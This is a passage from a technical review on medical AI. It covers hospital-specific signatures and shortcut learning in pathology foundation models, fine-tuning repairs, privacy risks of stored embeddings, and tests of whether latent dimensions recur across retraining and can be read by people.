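A single score can hide the patches for which the hospital matters most. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) found that on PathoROB's lymph node images the index used only 10–46% of the patches, depending on the model. The rest had no informative neighbors within the fixed range. They therefore gave every patch its own margin:

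$$m = \frac{d_{\text{hospital}} - d_{\text{disease}}}{d_{\text{hospital}} + d_{\text{disease}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{disease}}$ is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and $d_{\text{hospital}}$ is the average distance to the five nearest patches from the same hospital with another diagnosis. A negative margin means that the same-hospital patches are closer, so the embedding reflects the hospital more strongly than the disease. The margin was zero or less for 13% of patches with Virchow2 and 99% with Hibou-L, although both models' embeddings separated tumor from normal tissue with at least 97% accuracy.

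A buyer can't judge robustness from a model's size. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness. But *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve models against eleven realistic image disturbances and found that mid-sized networks were at least as robust as larger ones. Grisi and colleagues also included a network trained on ordinary photographs. Its typical margin on the lymph node images was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models, but it was the worst at recognizing tumors.

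A much simpler test may be enough for ranking models. Grisi and colleagues found that ranking models by how accurately a nearest-neighbor classifier identified the hospital gave almost the reverse of their order on the new margin, with a rank correlation of −0.94. The margins are more useful for finding vulnerable patches within one model, though the team has not yet demonstrated that use.

### How a signature becomes a wrong diagnosis

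A hospital signature does the most harm when hospital and disease are correlated in the training data. Suppose Hospital A is a cancer center that contributes 90 tumor slides and 10 normal ones, while Hospital B contributes 10 tumor slides and 90 normal ones. A classifier that ignores the tissue and labels every slide from Hospital A as tumor and every slide from Hospital B as normal is right 90% of the time. It would also score about 90% on new slides collected in the same way, so an ordinary test would not reveal that it misses every tumor at Hospital B.

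BIFOLD, a Berlin institute involved in PathoROB, describes a real case in which a model confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

On a balanced test set, with equal numbers of tumor and normal slides from each hospital, the invented classifier drops to 50%, which exposes the shortcut. PathoROB includes a more gradual version of this test, which Grisi and colleagues adapted to prostate biopsies from two hospitals. They kept the number of training slides and the overall share of each hospital and diagnosis fixed, and varied only the correlation between hospital and diagnosis, from none to complete. They tested the classifiers on balanced slides from the same hospitals. Averaged over all the correlation levels, classifiers built on the model MOOZY lost 6.5% of their advantage over guessing, and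 those built on Prov-GigaPath lost 24.5%.

A developer should also hold out whole hospitals for testing, because a random split puts slides from every hospital in both the training and test sets. Grisi and colleagues tested on 324 biopsies from another collection. With Prov-GigaPath, accuracy on these was only 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, even when hospital and diagnosis were unrelated in training. As the two became more strongly correlated in training, accuracy fell by an average of only 1.2% in relative terms. The model looked stable because its accuracy was already close to chance, so any report of the drop has to include the starting accuracy.

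The margin predicted resistance to the shortcut well on balanced slides from familiar hospitals and less well on slides from new ones. For patch-level models, the rank correlations were 0.88–0.93 and 0.64–0.85, respectively. A hospital about to install a system mostly wants to know how it will perform on slides from a new hospital, so the margin can help it choose candidates but can't replace a test on its own slides.

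Some evidence suggests that hospital signatures matter with ordinary data too. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) compared eight models on 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. Models whose embeddings clustered more by hospital tended to classify the tumors less accurately. The clustering accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy between models when they used a simple similarity-based classifier, and 35% when they used one that learned which patches to weigh most. These figures are rough because there were so few models, and other differences between the models could explain part of the pattern.

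### Monitoring after installation

Tests run before installation cannot cover a scanner the hospital buys later, though simulation can help a little. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) proposes altering images toward measured staining conditions, which lets a developer connect a drop in performance to a specific property of the stain.

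Once the system is running, the hospital could keep a set of reference slides and rescan them whenever it changes the scanner or the software. Because the tissue is the same, a shift in the scores would suggest that the change caused it, and the hospital could detect this without waiting for new diagnoses. Stains fade, so the hospital would need to replace the slides occasionally. Testing a change of stain would require fresh slices from the same tissue blocks.

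The hospital should also track the rate of positive results for each scanner and each clinic that sends samples. A jump in one of these rates is a reason to look closer, but it could just mean that the clinic has started seeing different patients.

### Repairing the models

In July 2026, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues) reported the company Waiv's attempt to remove the signature from ten models by training them further. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The table lists the index alongside two usefulness scores, both out of 100. The slide score averages results on 63 tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, and the patch score measures how well linear classifiers perform on single patches.

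| Model | Robustness index | Slide score | Patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 54.1 → 55.8 | 79.3 → 80.7 |
| Phikon | 0.476 → 0.630 | 53.3 → 55.0 | 80.2 → 79.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 → 0.885 | 54.5 → 56.7 | 82.4 → 83.0 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 55.6 → 57.3 | 86.3 → 85.5 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 54.6 → 58.0 | 84.4 → 84.6 |
| AquaViT | 0.793 → 0.875 | 56.2 → 57.1 | 82.7 → 82.4 |
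| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 → 0.917 | 54.4 → 56.8 | 83.7 → 84.0 |
| H0-mini | 0.814 → 0.868 | 56.7 → 56.9 | 83.5 → 82.4 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 55.4 → 56.8 | 84.8 → 85.1 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 → 0.918 | 54.0 → 55.8 | 85.1 → 85.3 |

The paper's summary describes this as an improvement with no observed trade-off, which is true of most of the averages, but four of the ten patch scores fell and individual tasks varied more. For predicting HER2 status, which helps determine a breast cancer patient's treatment, five models improved and five got worse, with UNI2-h's AUROC dropping from 0.67 to 0.64. Changes this small could be noise, but a hospital that needs a model for one task should check the results on that task. The 43% performance gain in the summary is the average improvement in the models' summed leaderboard ranks. The slide scores rose by about 3%, from 54.9 to 56.6.

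The repair carried over to hospitals whose images were not used for it. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph node patches from five Dutch centers clustered by center, regardless of whether the patch contained cancer. Afterward, they clustered by whether cancer was present instead. Phikon improved much less. Its index reached only 0.24 on PathoROB's lymph node images, so the hospital still dominated its embeddings. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly measure how well a model predicts a biomarker or survival at a new hospital.

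Researchers disagree about whether the signature can be removed completely. De Jong and colleagues doubted that it could, because hospitals treat different patients. A cancer center's slides differ from a general hospital's in stain and in how sick the patients are, so deleting everything that identifies the hospital would also delete some medical information. Filiot and colleagues infer from their results that the scanner and stain information was mostly a nuisance. Both could be right, because a scanner's effect on the image is only one of the differences between hospitals.

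For a single task, adding a few slides with varied staining to the training data may be an easier remedy. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of seven models on soft tissue tumors, reports that several were encouragingly robust, particularly when their training data included such slides.

### Toolkits for finding shortcuts

The robustness index covers one suspected shortcut at a time. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts in one software package. These methods check whether an embedding still reveals an attribute, such as the hospital or the patient's sex, among patients with the same diagnosis. This restriction matters because a disease that is more common in one group will leave some trace of the group in any useful embedding.

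The team tested 12 of the methods on artificial embeddings, and three reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms. But only five methods detected a weak shortcut that shifted some of the numbers by 0.2 standard deviations, so the rule would have missed it. Real chest X-ray embeddings encode patients' sex, but only two to five of the ten more reliable methods flagged this. An auditor therefore can't confirm a shortcut from one alarm or rule one out from a low count.

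Someone also has to record the attribute before any of these methods can look for it. If a hospital never noted which technician prepared each slide, the toolkit can't find the technician's signature.

### Whether an embedding counts as anonymous

In Europe, a hospital that wants to share embeddings can't treat them as anonymous just because they look like meaningless numbers and contain no names. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued guidelines in 2026 with three criteria for anonymity, as Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*. Nobody should be able to isolate a person's record, link records that belong to the same person, or infer information about the person.

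Bajar and colleagues tested linkage and inference on brain scans from two research collections, using five pretrained encoders, none of which had been trained to recognize people. For each scan, they found the most similar embedding among all the other scans. With the riskiest encoder, this closest match belonged to the same patient more than 90% of the time in one collection and up to 99% in the other. Guessing would have succeeded less than 3% of the time. A classifier could also predict patients' recorded sex from the embeddings, with a balanced accuracy of up to 90.9% in one collection and 95.5% in the other.

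These collections contained only 150 and 69 people, each with at least one other scan to match against. Finding one patient among millions would be harder. To learn who a patient was, an outsider would also need another scan of that person with a name attached, whereas predicting the patient's sex requires no such scan. The embeddings clearly failed two of the Board's criteria in this setting, and the paper concludes that replacing scans with embeddings does not by itself make the data anonymous.

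Removing the face from a scan doesn't solve the problem either. Bajar and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which 66–73% of people could still be identified from the brain alone after four face-removal methods were tested. Face recognition embeddings are an even clearer case, because they are designed to match pictures of the same person and so fail the linkage criterion whenever they work.

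With text, an outsider may recover the input itself. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained networks to reconstruct short texts of 60–80 characters from their embeddings. For text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, and 24.5% of general instructions. The rate for health prompts was 31.6% with an embedding model from Mistral and 14.8% with an older open model. The health prompts were questions, many with easily guessed stock openings, so the results don't show how much of a clinical note someone could recover. They also come from a single method, and a better one might recover more. Elaasar and Lopes cite a 2023 study that recovered 92% of somewhat longer texts in its best setting.

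There is less evidence on medical records. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) examines databases that mark an embedding as deleted but leave it in storage. The researchers recovered 65% of patient names from these leftover embeddings, though the records were apparently artificial. The same approach recovered almost nothing from 100 real intensive care records. The researchers attribute this to a reconstruction model that had not been adapted to clinical language, and adapting it improved the results 26.6-fold from a very low base. A hospital therefore can't rely on the weak result as lasting protection.

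### Protecting stored embeddings

Actually erasing the embeddings from the database is the simplest and most effective defense in these studies. *Ghost Vectors* recovered no names after this was done. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and an explicit assessment of how much someone could reconstruct. In practice, this means protecting embeddings about as strictly as the records they came from.

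A hospital that wants to release embeddings can first measure the risk on its own data. Bajar and colleagues describe a score from 0 to 1 for how well embedding similarity distinguishes same-patient pairs of scans from different-patient pairs. The hospital can compute it using only repeat scans and its own records of which patient each scan came from. The risk varied considerably between encoders, so switching encoders may help. But a low score applies only to the similarity measure the hospital used.

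Other defenses change the data. Adding random noise to the embeddings makes reconstruction harder, but enough noise will also obscure the medical information. *Semantics versus Identity* (2025) describes a system that separates the parts of an image's code related to identity from those related to medicine, then generates a new image from only the medical parts. This works less well when the two kinds of information overlap, as in a brain scan, where the shape of the brain helps doctors diagnose dementia and also identifies the patient.

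## Checking whether retraining would find the same factors

A network starts training from random values determined by a number called the random seed. Suppose a cardiologist studies the third dimension of an ECG code, concludes that it reflects aging, and writes this in the system's manual. The hospital later retrains the network with a different seed. If no dimension of the new code behaves like the old third one, the manual described something that arose by chance in the first training run.

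Factors are identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine them, up to harmless changes such as order, sign and scale. A factor is still the same if retraining moves it from third place to seventh or turns its high values into low ones. But retraining can also blend it with another factor, which makes it a different factor even if the network reconstructs its inputs just as well.

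### Two codes that fit equally well

Suppose heartbeats vary in only two ways: with age ($a$) and with heart size ($h$). Both factors follow a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent. One network learns $a$ and $h$. Another learns

$$u = \frac{a+h}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-h}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If you plot $a$ against $h$ for many patients, you get a round cloud of points. The second network has turned the axes by 45 degrees and flipped one of them, which leaves the shape of the cloud unchanged, so $u$ and $v$ are also independent and each follows a standard bell curve. The second decoder can recover $a = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $h = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ and then draw exactly what the first decoder draws, so both codes fit the recordings equally well.

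The two codes still lead to different explanations. Two patients can be equally old for this population ($a = 1$) while one has a large heart ($h = 1$) and the other a small heart ($h = -1$). Their values of $u$ are then 1.41 and 0. If the hospital has labeled $u$ "age", the second patient's doctor will read that the patient is of average age. A casual check would not reveal the error, because $u$ has a correlation of 0.71 with $a$.

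### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The bell curves make the example easy to follow, but the problem doesn't depend on them. Locatello and colleagues, in their 2019 study of common assumptions, proved a general version. Let $c = (c_1, \dots, c_d)$ be two or more independent factors, so that $p(c) = \prod_i p(c_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that

$$f(c) \text{ has the same distribution as } c, \qquad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial c_j} \neq 0 \text{ for all } i, j$$

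at almost every point. In words, the new factors are statistically indistinguishable from the old ones, yet every new factor depends on every old one.

To build such an $f$, the proof converts each factor into a bell curve by matching percentiles, rotates the bell curves so that every new axis mixes all the old ones, and then converts the results back to the original distributions, again by percentile. A decoder that begins by undoing $f$ generates exactly the same data as before. A code that is disentangled with respect to one set of factors must be entangled with respect to the other, and no amount of unlabeled data can show which set is real.

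The theorem covers arbitrary data and assumes only independence. It doesn't rule out finding the true factors when the data have helpful structure and the training method favors solutions with that structure. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) make this point for practitioners in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, noting that some models may naturally converge on the true factors. A developer who claims to have found real factors therefore has to state which assumptions made that possible.

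### How much the seed matters in practice

The 2019 study tested whether common methods succeed anyway. The team trained 12,600 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven image datasets, with six settings of each method's main penalty and 50 seeds per setting. They scored each model with six measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty setting together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. A model with a bad setting could outscore one with a good setting if it had a luckier seed. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) found the same thing, with one disentanglement score for the β-VAE ranging from 0.157 to 0.471 on images of small white shapes.

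Reconstruction error and the other quantities available without labels had no consistent relationship with disentanglement, so developers could not rely on them to pick out the good runs. The team also tried choosing settings on one dataset, where the factors were known, and using them on another. The resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one only 59.3% of the time, and 54.9% of the time when the measure of disentanglement also changed.

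Checking that the dimensions are independent can also mislead developers. Most of the methods penalize dependence between the noisy values that the encoder samples during training, but people who use the learned code normally take the means. As the penalty grew, the sampled values generally became less correlated, while the means became more correlated. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an expanded version of the study, covers more than 14,000 models and eight datasets, including real photographs of a robot arm, and reaches the same main conclusions.

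### Two scores that need the true factors

The mutual information gap measures whether one dimension holds most of the information about a factor. For each factor $c_k$, take the two dimensions that carry the most information about it, $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$, and compute

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(c_k; z_{(1)}) - I(c_k; z_{(2)})}{H(c_k)}$$

where $K$ is the number of factors and $H(c_k)$ is the total information in the factor, after sorting its values into bins. The score is 1 when a single dimension captures each factor completely and no other dimension carries any of it.

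For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$, the mutual information is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$. In the rotated code, $u$ and $v$ each have a squared correlation of ½ with $a$, so each carries $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, or about 0.35 nats, of information about $a$, and the difference between them is zero. The same holds for $h$, so the rotated code scores 0, while the original code scores 1.

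DCI disentanglement looks at it from the other side and asks how many factors each dimension serves. The evaluator trains a model to predict each factor from the code and records how important each dimension was. The score is

$$D = \sum_j w_j (1 - H_j)$$

where $w_j$ is dimension $j$'s share of the total importance. $H_j$ is the entropy of how its importance divides among the factors, scaled so that 0 means it serves one factor and 1 means it serves all of them equally. In the rotated code, both dimensions are equally important for $a$ and $h$, so this score is also 0.

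The scores can disagree. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that a code that has lost nine of ten factors can still have a perfect DCI disentanglement score, because any dimension that serves only one factor scores perfectly. The code's mutual information gap would be at most 0.1, because each lost factor contributes zero to the average. The paper found that every such measure fails in at least one common situation.

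A bigger obstacle is that neither formula can be computed without the true factors. Researchers know these for computer-generated shapes because they chose them. Nobody has a complete list of what makes one heartbeat differ from another, or one borrower from another. A hospital can score its code against factors it has measured, such as age, but this tests only those factors. There may also be more than one correct list. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) points out that hue and saturation describe color as validly as amounts of red, green and blue, but that these scores penalize a code that uses a different system from the evaluator's. A heart's shape could likewise be described by length and width, or by volume and roundness.

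### Assumptions that can pin the factors down

The most direct remedy is to label some examples. If a hospital knows $a$ for even a modest number of patients, it can find the direction in the code that tracks $a$ and rotate the axes so that one lines up with it. This works only for factors that someone has thought of and can measure.

Paired examples require less knowledge, because the developer supplies two inputs that differ in some factors and share the rest, such as two nearby frames of a video, without saying which factors changed. One method estimates which dimensions the pair shares and forces the two inputs' codes to agree on them. If only heart size changed, only $h$ would differ in the original code, whereas both $u$ and $v$ would differ in the alternative, so the training can favor the original. A hospital could use recordings of the same patient before and after exercise. A lender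 worried about sex or race has no such pairs, because nobody can observe the same applicant as a member of another group.

A third kind of help is an auxiliary variable, which is extra recorded information that varies with the factors. Suppose one hospital sees patients of all ages and another sees only a narrow age range. The cloud of points is round for the first hospital and squashed along the age axis for the second, so the axes are no longer interchangeable. This assumes that age affects the recordings identically in both places, but the hospital signatures in pathology images make that doubtful.

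*Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) gives evidence that such labels can help with real data. The researchers trained the model from ten random seeds with labels for different operating conditions, then measured how well the matched dimensions agreed across all 45 pairs of runs. The average agreement was 0.81, compared with 0.66 when all the data counted as one condition and 0.60 with shuffled labels. The lower agreement with shuffled labels suggests that the content of the labels made the difference. *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning* (2026) proves that factors can be recovered when the data come from several environments that differ because of deliberate interventions, as in a laboratory experiment.

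Such guarantees have a mixed record outside theory. For *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built an optical experiment whose true factors were the control settings. None of the methods they chose recovered the settings consistently, and most failed even on a simpler simulated version. *CausalVerse* (2025) tested methods on realistic simulations. In image scenes that didn't meet the methods' assumptions, every method averaged below 0.6 on matching individual factors. One of them, contrastive learning, scored 0.29–0.63 on individual factors, although its codes explained at least 96% of the variation in the factors. A good predictor could use such a code, but a person reading one dimension at a time would be misled because each dimension can mix several factors.

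### A restriction on the decoder

The remaining approach restricts how factors can affect the output. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that small changes in different factors move the output in perpendicular directions. If $g$ is the function that turns factors into data, this means

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial c_i} \cdot \frac{\partial g}{\partial c_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

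In the two-factor example, suppose that age and heart size have perpendicular effects on the heartbeat, of strengths $s_a$ and $s_h$. For the rotated axes, the product above is $(s_a^2 - s_h^2)/2$. This is zero only if the strengths are equal, so the restriction rules out the rotated code whenever they differ. The team's general proof for independent factors allows at most one of them to follow a bell curve, which excludes the ambiguous case.

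They also extend the result to correlated factors, provided that every combination of factor values is possible. They compare the factors to a row of sliders, each of which can move through its full range wherever the others are set. The proof also requires a smooth, reversible, noise-free relationship between factors and data, and a technical condition on how factors interact.

They tested the theory on 720 models trained on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Models with and without the restriction fit the data equally well, but only the restricted models reliably recovered the factors, often almost perfectly. Correlated factors were about as easy to recover as independent ones.

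The same idea helps explain why VAEs sometimes succeed. The separate noise on each dimension pushes the decoder toward perpendicular effects. Simon and colleagues removed this pressure by letting the noise take more flexible shapes, and left everything else about the β-VAE unchanged. The averages over ten seeds fell on both image collections:

| Images | Score | Separate noise | Flexible noise |
|---|---|---|---|
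| Small white shapes | Mutual information gap | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Small white shapes | DCI disentanglement | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Colored 3D objects | Mutual information gap | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Colored 3D objects | DCI disentanglement | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Even the ordinary β-VAE was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 0.30 around the 0.53.

Simon and colleagues' result is compatible with the 2019 theorem, which allowed for added assumptions of this kind, although they describe it as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. A hospital or a bank needs to know whether the assumption is true of its data.

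Impossible combinations of factors are a problem, but correlation alone is not. For example, a borrower's credit history can't be longer than the borrower's life, and a heart can't hold more blood after it contracts than before. A developer could replace the length of credit history with its share of the borrower's life, which can take any value at any age. The recovered factor would then be that share, so explanations would have to describe it as a share rather than a length.

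Perpendicular effects also seem unlikely in many medical recordings. Thicker heart muscle tends to raise the main spike of an ECG, while more tissue between the heart and the electrodes tends to lower it, often in the same leads and at the same moment. These effects are closer to opposite than perpendicular, and they can partly cancel out. Two different patients may then have nearly the same trace, so the relationship is no longer reversible. Similarly, in credit records, job loss and overspending both lead to missed payments and rising balances. Real recordings also contain noise. Simon and colleagues say that enforcing the restriction efficiently on large inputs is still an open problem. Their result is a good reason to try such a restriction, but it doesn't prove that a clinical code found the right factors.

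### Correlated factors can produce stable mixtures

Most codes in use come from VAEs that assume independent factors, so correlation between the true factors directly causes problems. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that when a model assumes independence but the true factors are correlated, it must be entangled to fit the data perfectly. The paper uses the example of height and foot length. A model with a separate, independent dimension for each would generate tall people with tiny feet far too often. A model with one dimension for overall size and another for the difference fits the data better.

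They trained 4,260 models to test whether current methods avoid this, and the methods generally did not. In one image dataset, they made object size and viewing angle strongly correlated. Even the model with the highest DCI score, out of 180, had two dimensions that each mixed size and angle. One dimension followed the direction in which size and angle increased together, and the other ran across that direction, much like $u$ and $v$ in the example above. Using a few labels after training, or paired examples during training, helped separate the factors.

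Age and blood pressure rise together in most patient populations, as do income and savings among borrowers. A VAE trained on such data may well learn one factor that blends the two variables, and because the blend fits the data better than separate factors would, it may learn the same blend every time it is retrained.

### Running the retraining check

A developer without labels can still find out which dimensions survive retraining. Duan and colleagues proposed a method that scores a model by how closely its dimensions match those of models trained with other seeds. Their reasoning was that disentangled VAE codes should differ only in order and sign, while entangled codes can differ by any rotation. The steps below adapt their approach to find the individual dimensions that recur:

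1. Train about ten models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed.
2. Encode the same held-out patients with every model, and drop dimensions that hardly vary.
3. For each pair of models, correlate every dimension of one with every dimension of the other and ignore the signs. Then find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation.
4. Count a dimension as recurring if its match exceeds a preset threshold in nearly all the other runs.
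5. Report the threshold and the share of dimensions that recurred, and name only those.

In the two-factor example, $u$ has a correlation of 0.71 with $a$, so a threshold of 0.7 would accept an even mixture of two factors as a match. A threshold of 0.9 requires the two dimensions to share at least 81% of their variation.

Duan and colleagues tested their score on 5,400 models. On the datasets with known factors, its rankings of the models correlated with those from label-based scores at 0.54 on average, while the label-based rankings correlated with one another at 0.67. The score is therefore a fairly good substitute when labels are missing. They varied the number of comparisons per model in only one case, where five were enough to give reasonable results. However, the score doesn't penalize a code for leaving factors out, so a code with three stable dimensions can score better than one with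 ten slightly less stable dimensions.

On real data, retraining may not find the same factors. *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder* (2026) trained a climate model's 20-dimension code with 50 seeds and matched the dimensions to those of a reference run. The average correlation was 0.65 for the most reproducible dimension and 0.44 for the least, both below the 0.71 that an even mixture of two factors would produce. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), only 21% of features recurred across three seeds. However, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that unstable features jointly span much the same space each time.

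When individual dimensions don't match across training runs, researchers can check whether the runs still lead to the same findings. Bonazzola, Ferrante and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised ensemble-based phenotyping enhances discoverability of genes related to left-ventricular morphology*, trained autoencoders on 3D models of the heart's left ventricle from UK Biobank. They pooled 384 latent dimensions from 36 runs that differed in seeds and settings, then searched for genetic locations associated with each dimension. Of the 49 locations that passed their strictest threshold, three appeared in 35 of the 36 runs, 21 appeared in more than half of the runs, and four appeared in only three runs.

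Someone who had trained a single model would probably have missed those four. The team sees this as an advantage of pooling because their goal was discovery, and a weak but real association can fall just short of the threshold in most runs. In a separate group of 5,470 participants, 28 of the 49 associations reached the ordinary 5% significance level and 47 had effects in the same direction. But for an operator who relies on one trained model, a finding that appears in three of 36 runs is a poor basis for explaining anything to a patient.

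Recurrence is also limited evidence because models trained on the same data can all learn the same misleading factor. Ten models can all learn the same blend of age and blood pressure if the two are correlated in the data, or the same laboratory's stain if they are trained on the same slides. Retraining on patients from a different hospital, where the correlations differ, is a harder test. A dimension that appears again there is a better candidate for a name, although only tests with people can show whether the name helps them.

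Statistical tests on a single trained model can't show whether retraining would find the same factors. David (2025), in *Probabilistic Digital Twins of Users*, trained a VAE on survey responses from 2,058 people and named dimension 33 "opinion strength and decisiveness". People with high values on this dimension gave about 63 more extreme answers and 73 fewer neutral ones than people with low values, a difference far too large to be chance. This is good evidence about dimension 33 of that model, but David acknowledges that the latent code is identifiable only up to rotation and rescaling, so another run could spread the same trait over several dimensions.

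An operator who mainly needs the names to keep their meaning can freeze the encoder. Dimension 33 of a frozen network always computes the same value from the same input, so people can learn how it behaves even if no other network would have produced it. The hospital or company then has to treat every retrained encoder as a new system, match its dimensions to the old ones, and withdraw the names of any that no longer match.

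## Testing whether people can read the latent dimensions

A latent dimension that recurs in every training run can still mean nothing to a cardiologist. Finding out whether people can read it requires testing it with them, but researchers often just publish a few pictures and a name they chose for the dimension themselves.

### When a name fits a dimension

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes naming latent dimensions as a kind of game. A person has a display of the latent code and a knob for each factor they already understand, such as a patient's age or heart size. They turn one knob and watch the display. If turning the age knob changes a dimension in a way they can follow, they can name that dimension "age".

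The code is *aligned* with the person's vocabulary if this works for every dimension that needs a name. In symbols, each such dimension $m_j$ has to satisfy

$$m_j = \mu_j(g_{\pi(j)}, n_j)$$

where $g_{\pi(j)}$ is a single factor the person understands and $n_j$ is random noise. Two conditions apply:

- The dimension depends on one factor only. If that factor stays fixed, changing all the others leaves the dimension where it was.
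- The relationship is monotonic on average. As the factor rises, the dimension either always tends to rise or always tends to fall.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is the same as disentanglement. The second is an extra requirement, and a perfectly disentangled code can fail it. Suppose a dimension depends only on age, but in this way:

| Patient's age | 30s | 40s | 50s | 60s | 70s |
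|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the dimension | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose one latent dimension takes a different value for each decade of patient age and responds to nothing else. If no other dimension carries information about age, the mutual information gap for age in decades is 1. DCI disentanglement is also perfect for this dimension if the evaluator uses a flexible enough predictor. But values of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to patients in their 70s, 30s and 50s. The rank correlation between age and the value is −0.1, so a doctor who reads high values as "old" will do no better than chance.

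A VAE is unlikely to scramble a factor this badly, because its noise forces neighboring codes to decode to similar inputs. Milder scrambling is common with angles. A shape turned by 1 degree looks almost the same as one turned by 359 degrees, yet a rotation dimension can have its lowest value for one and its highest for the other.

Marconato and colleagues recommend measuring alignment by testing the two conditions separately. For the second, they suggest using a rank correlation to check whether larger changes in a factor go with larger changes in the code. A DCI score based on a linear predictor covers both conditions, but it penalizes dimensions that rise consistently with a factor but not in a straight line. Both methods require labels for the factors.

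The factors in this definition come from a particular person's vocabulary and may differ from the factors that generated the data. The word "intraepithelial" can be essential to a doctor but meaningless to a patient, so a hospital that plans to show both groups the same factor names would have to test the names on both groups. Some looseness is acceptable, since people communicate well enough without agreeing exactly on what words mean. Several dimensions can also share a name, for instance if they jointly describe an object's position, as long as the person can anticipate how those dimensions will change.

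### Rebuilding a target with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested readability with a task that people can pass or fail. The screen shows a target and a second item, which the decoder produced from two different codes. The person changes the second item by moving sliders, one per latent dimension, and a percentage shows how closely it matches the target. They solve the question by reaching a 90% match, or 75% for handwritten digits, and may skip it after 30 seconds, or 45 for digits. Someone who knows what each slider does can set them one after another instead of having to search for a match.

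To validate the task, the team needed a model that was readable by design. They used two artificial datasets with five known factors each, and built models whose sliders controlled exactly those factors. One dataset contained small white shapes that varied in shape, size, rotation and position. The other contained curves that combined a straight line with a wave:

$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5)$$

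Here the five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, 15 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, tried the true factors, a plain autoencoder and a VAE. The table gives the average share of questions they solved.

| Data | Plain autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small white shapes | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
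| Lines and waves | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

The order matches the models' DCI scores, which for the shapes were 0.14, 0.40 and 1.00. The gap between the autoencoder and the true factors was still clear after correcting for the study's 435 statistical tests, but the VAE's differences from the other two were not. Even with the true factors, people failed a quarter of the shape questions, so a score of 0.6 on this task would be fairly good.

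Interviews with a few users were consistent with the scores. One user identified all five true-factor sliders for the shapes on the first question. With the VAE, the same user found that two sliders moved the shape diagonally, and had to experiment to place it. Both sliders mixed horizontal and vertical position, so neither met the first condition for a name.

Handwritten digits have no agreed list of true factors, so the team compared five learned models on them, with 15 people for each model. The plain autoencoder scored 0.38 and the VAE 0.40. Two methods designed to disentangle factors scored 0.51 and 0.62. A model trained on partly labeled data, which combined one of those methods with a separate control for which digit to draw, scored highest at 0.73. The autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the models for which the team reported it, so choosing by that measure would have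 meant using the least readable code.

The scores for the hardest models are probably too high. For the digits, Ross and colleagues kept only participants who solved at least one of the seven questions. This left 42% of participants for the ten-dimension autoencoder and 88% for the ten-dimension version of the partly labeled model.

When the sliders made no sense to them, people could still solve some questions by nudging one after another and watching the match percentage. One participant found this so easy that they could have held a conversation at the same time. Some of the autoencoder's 0.38 probably came from this searching, which is a good reason to also ask people what they think the sliders mean.

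### What people called the dimensions

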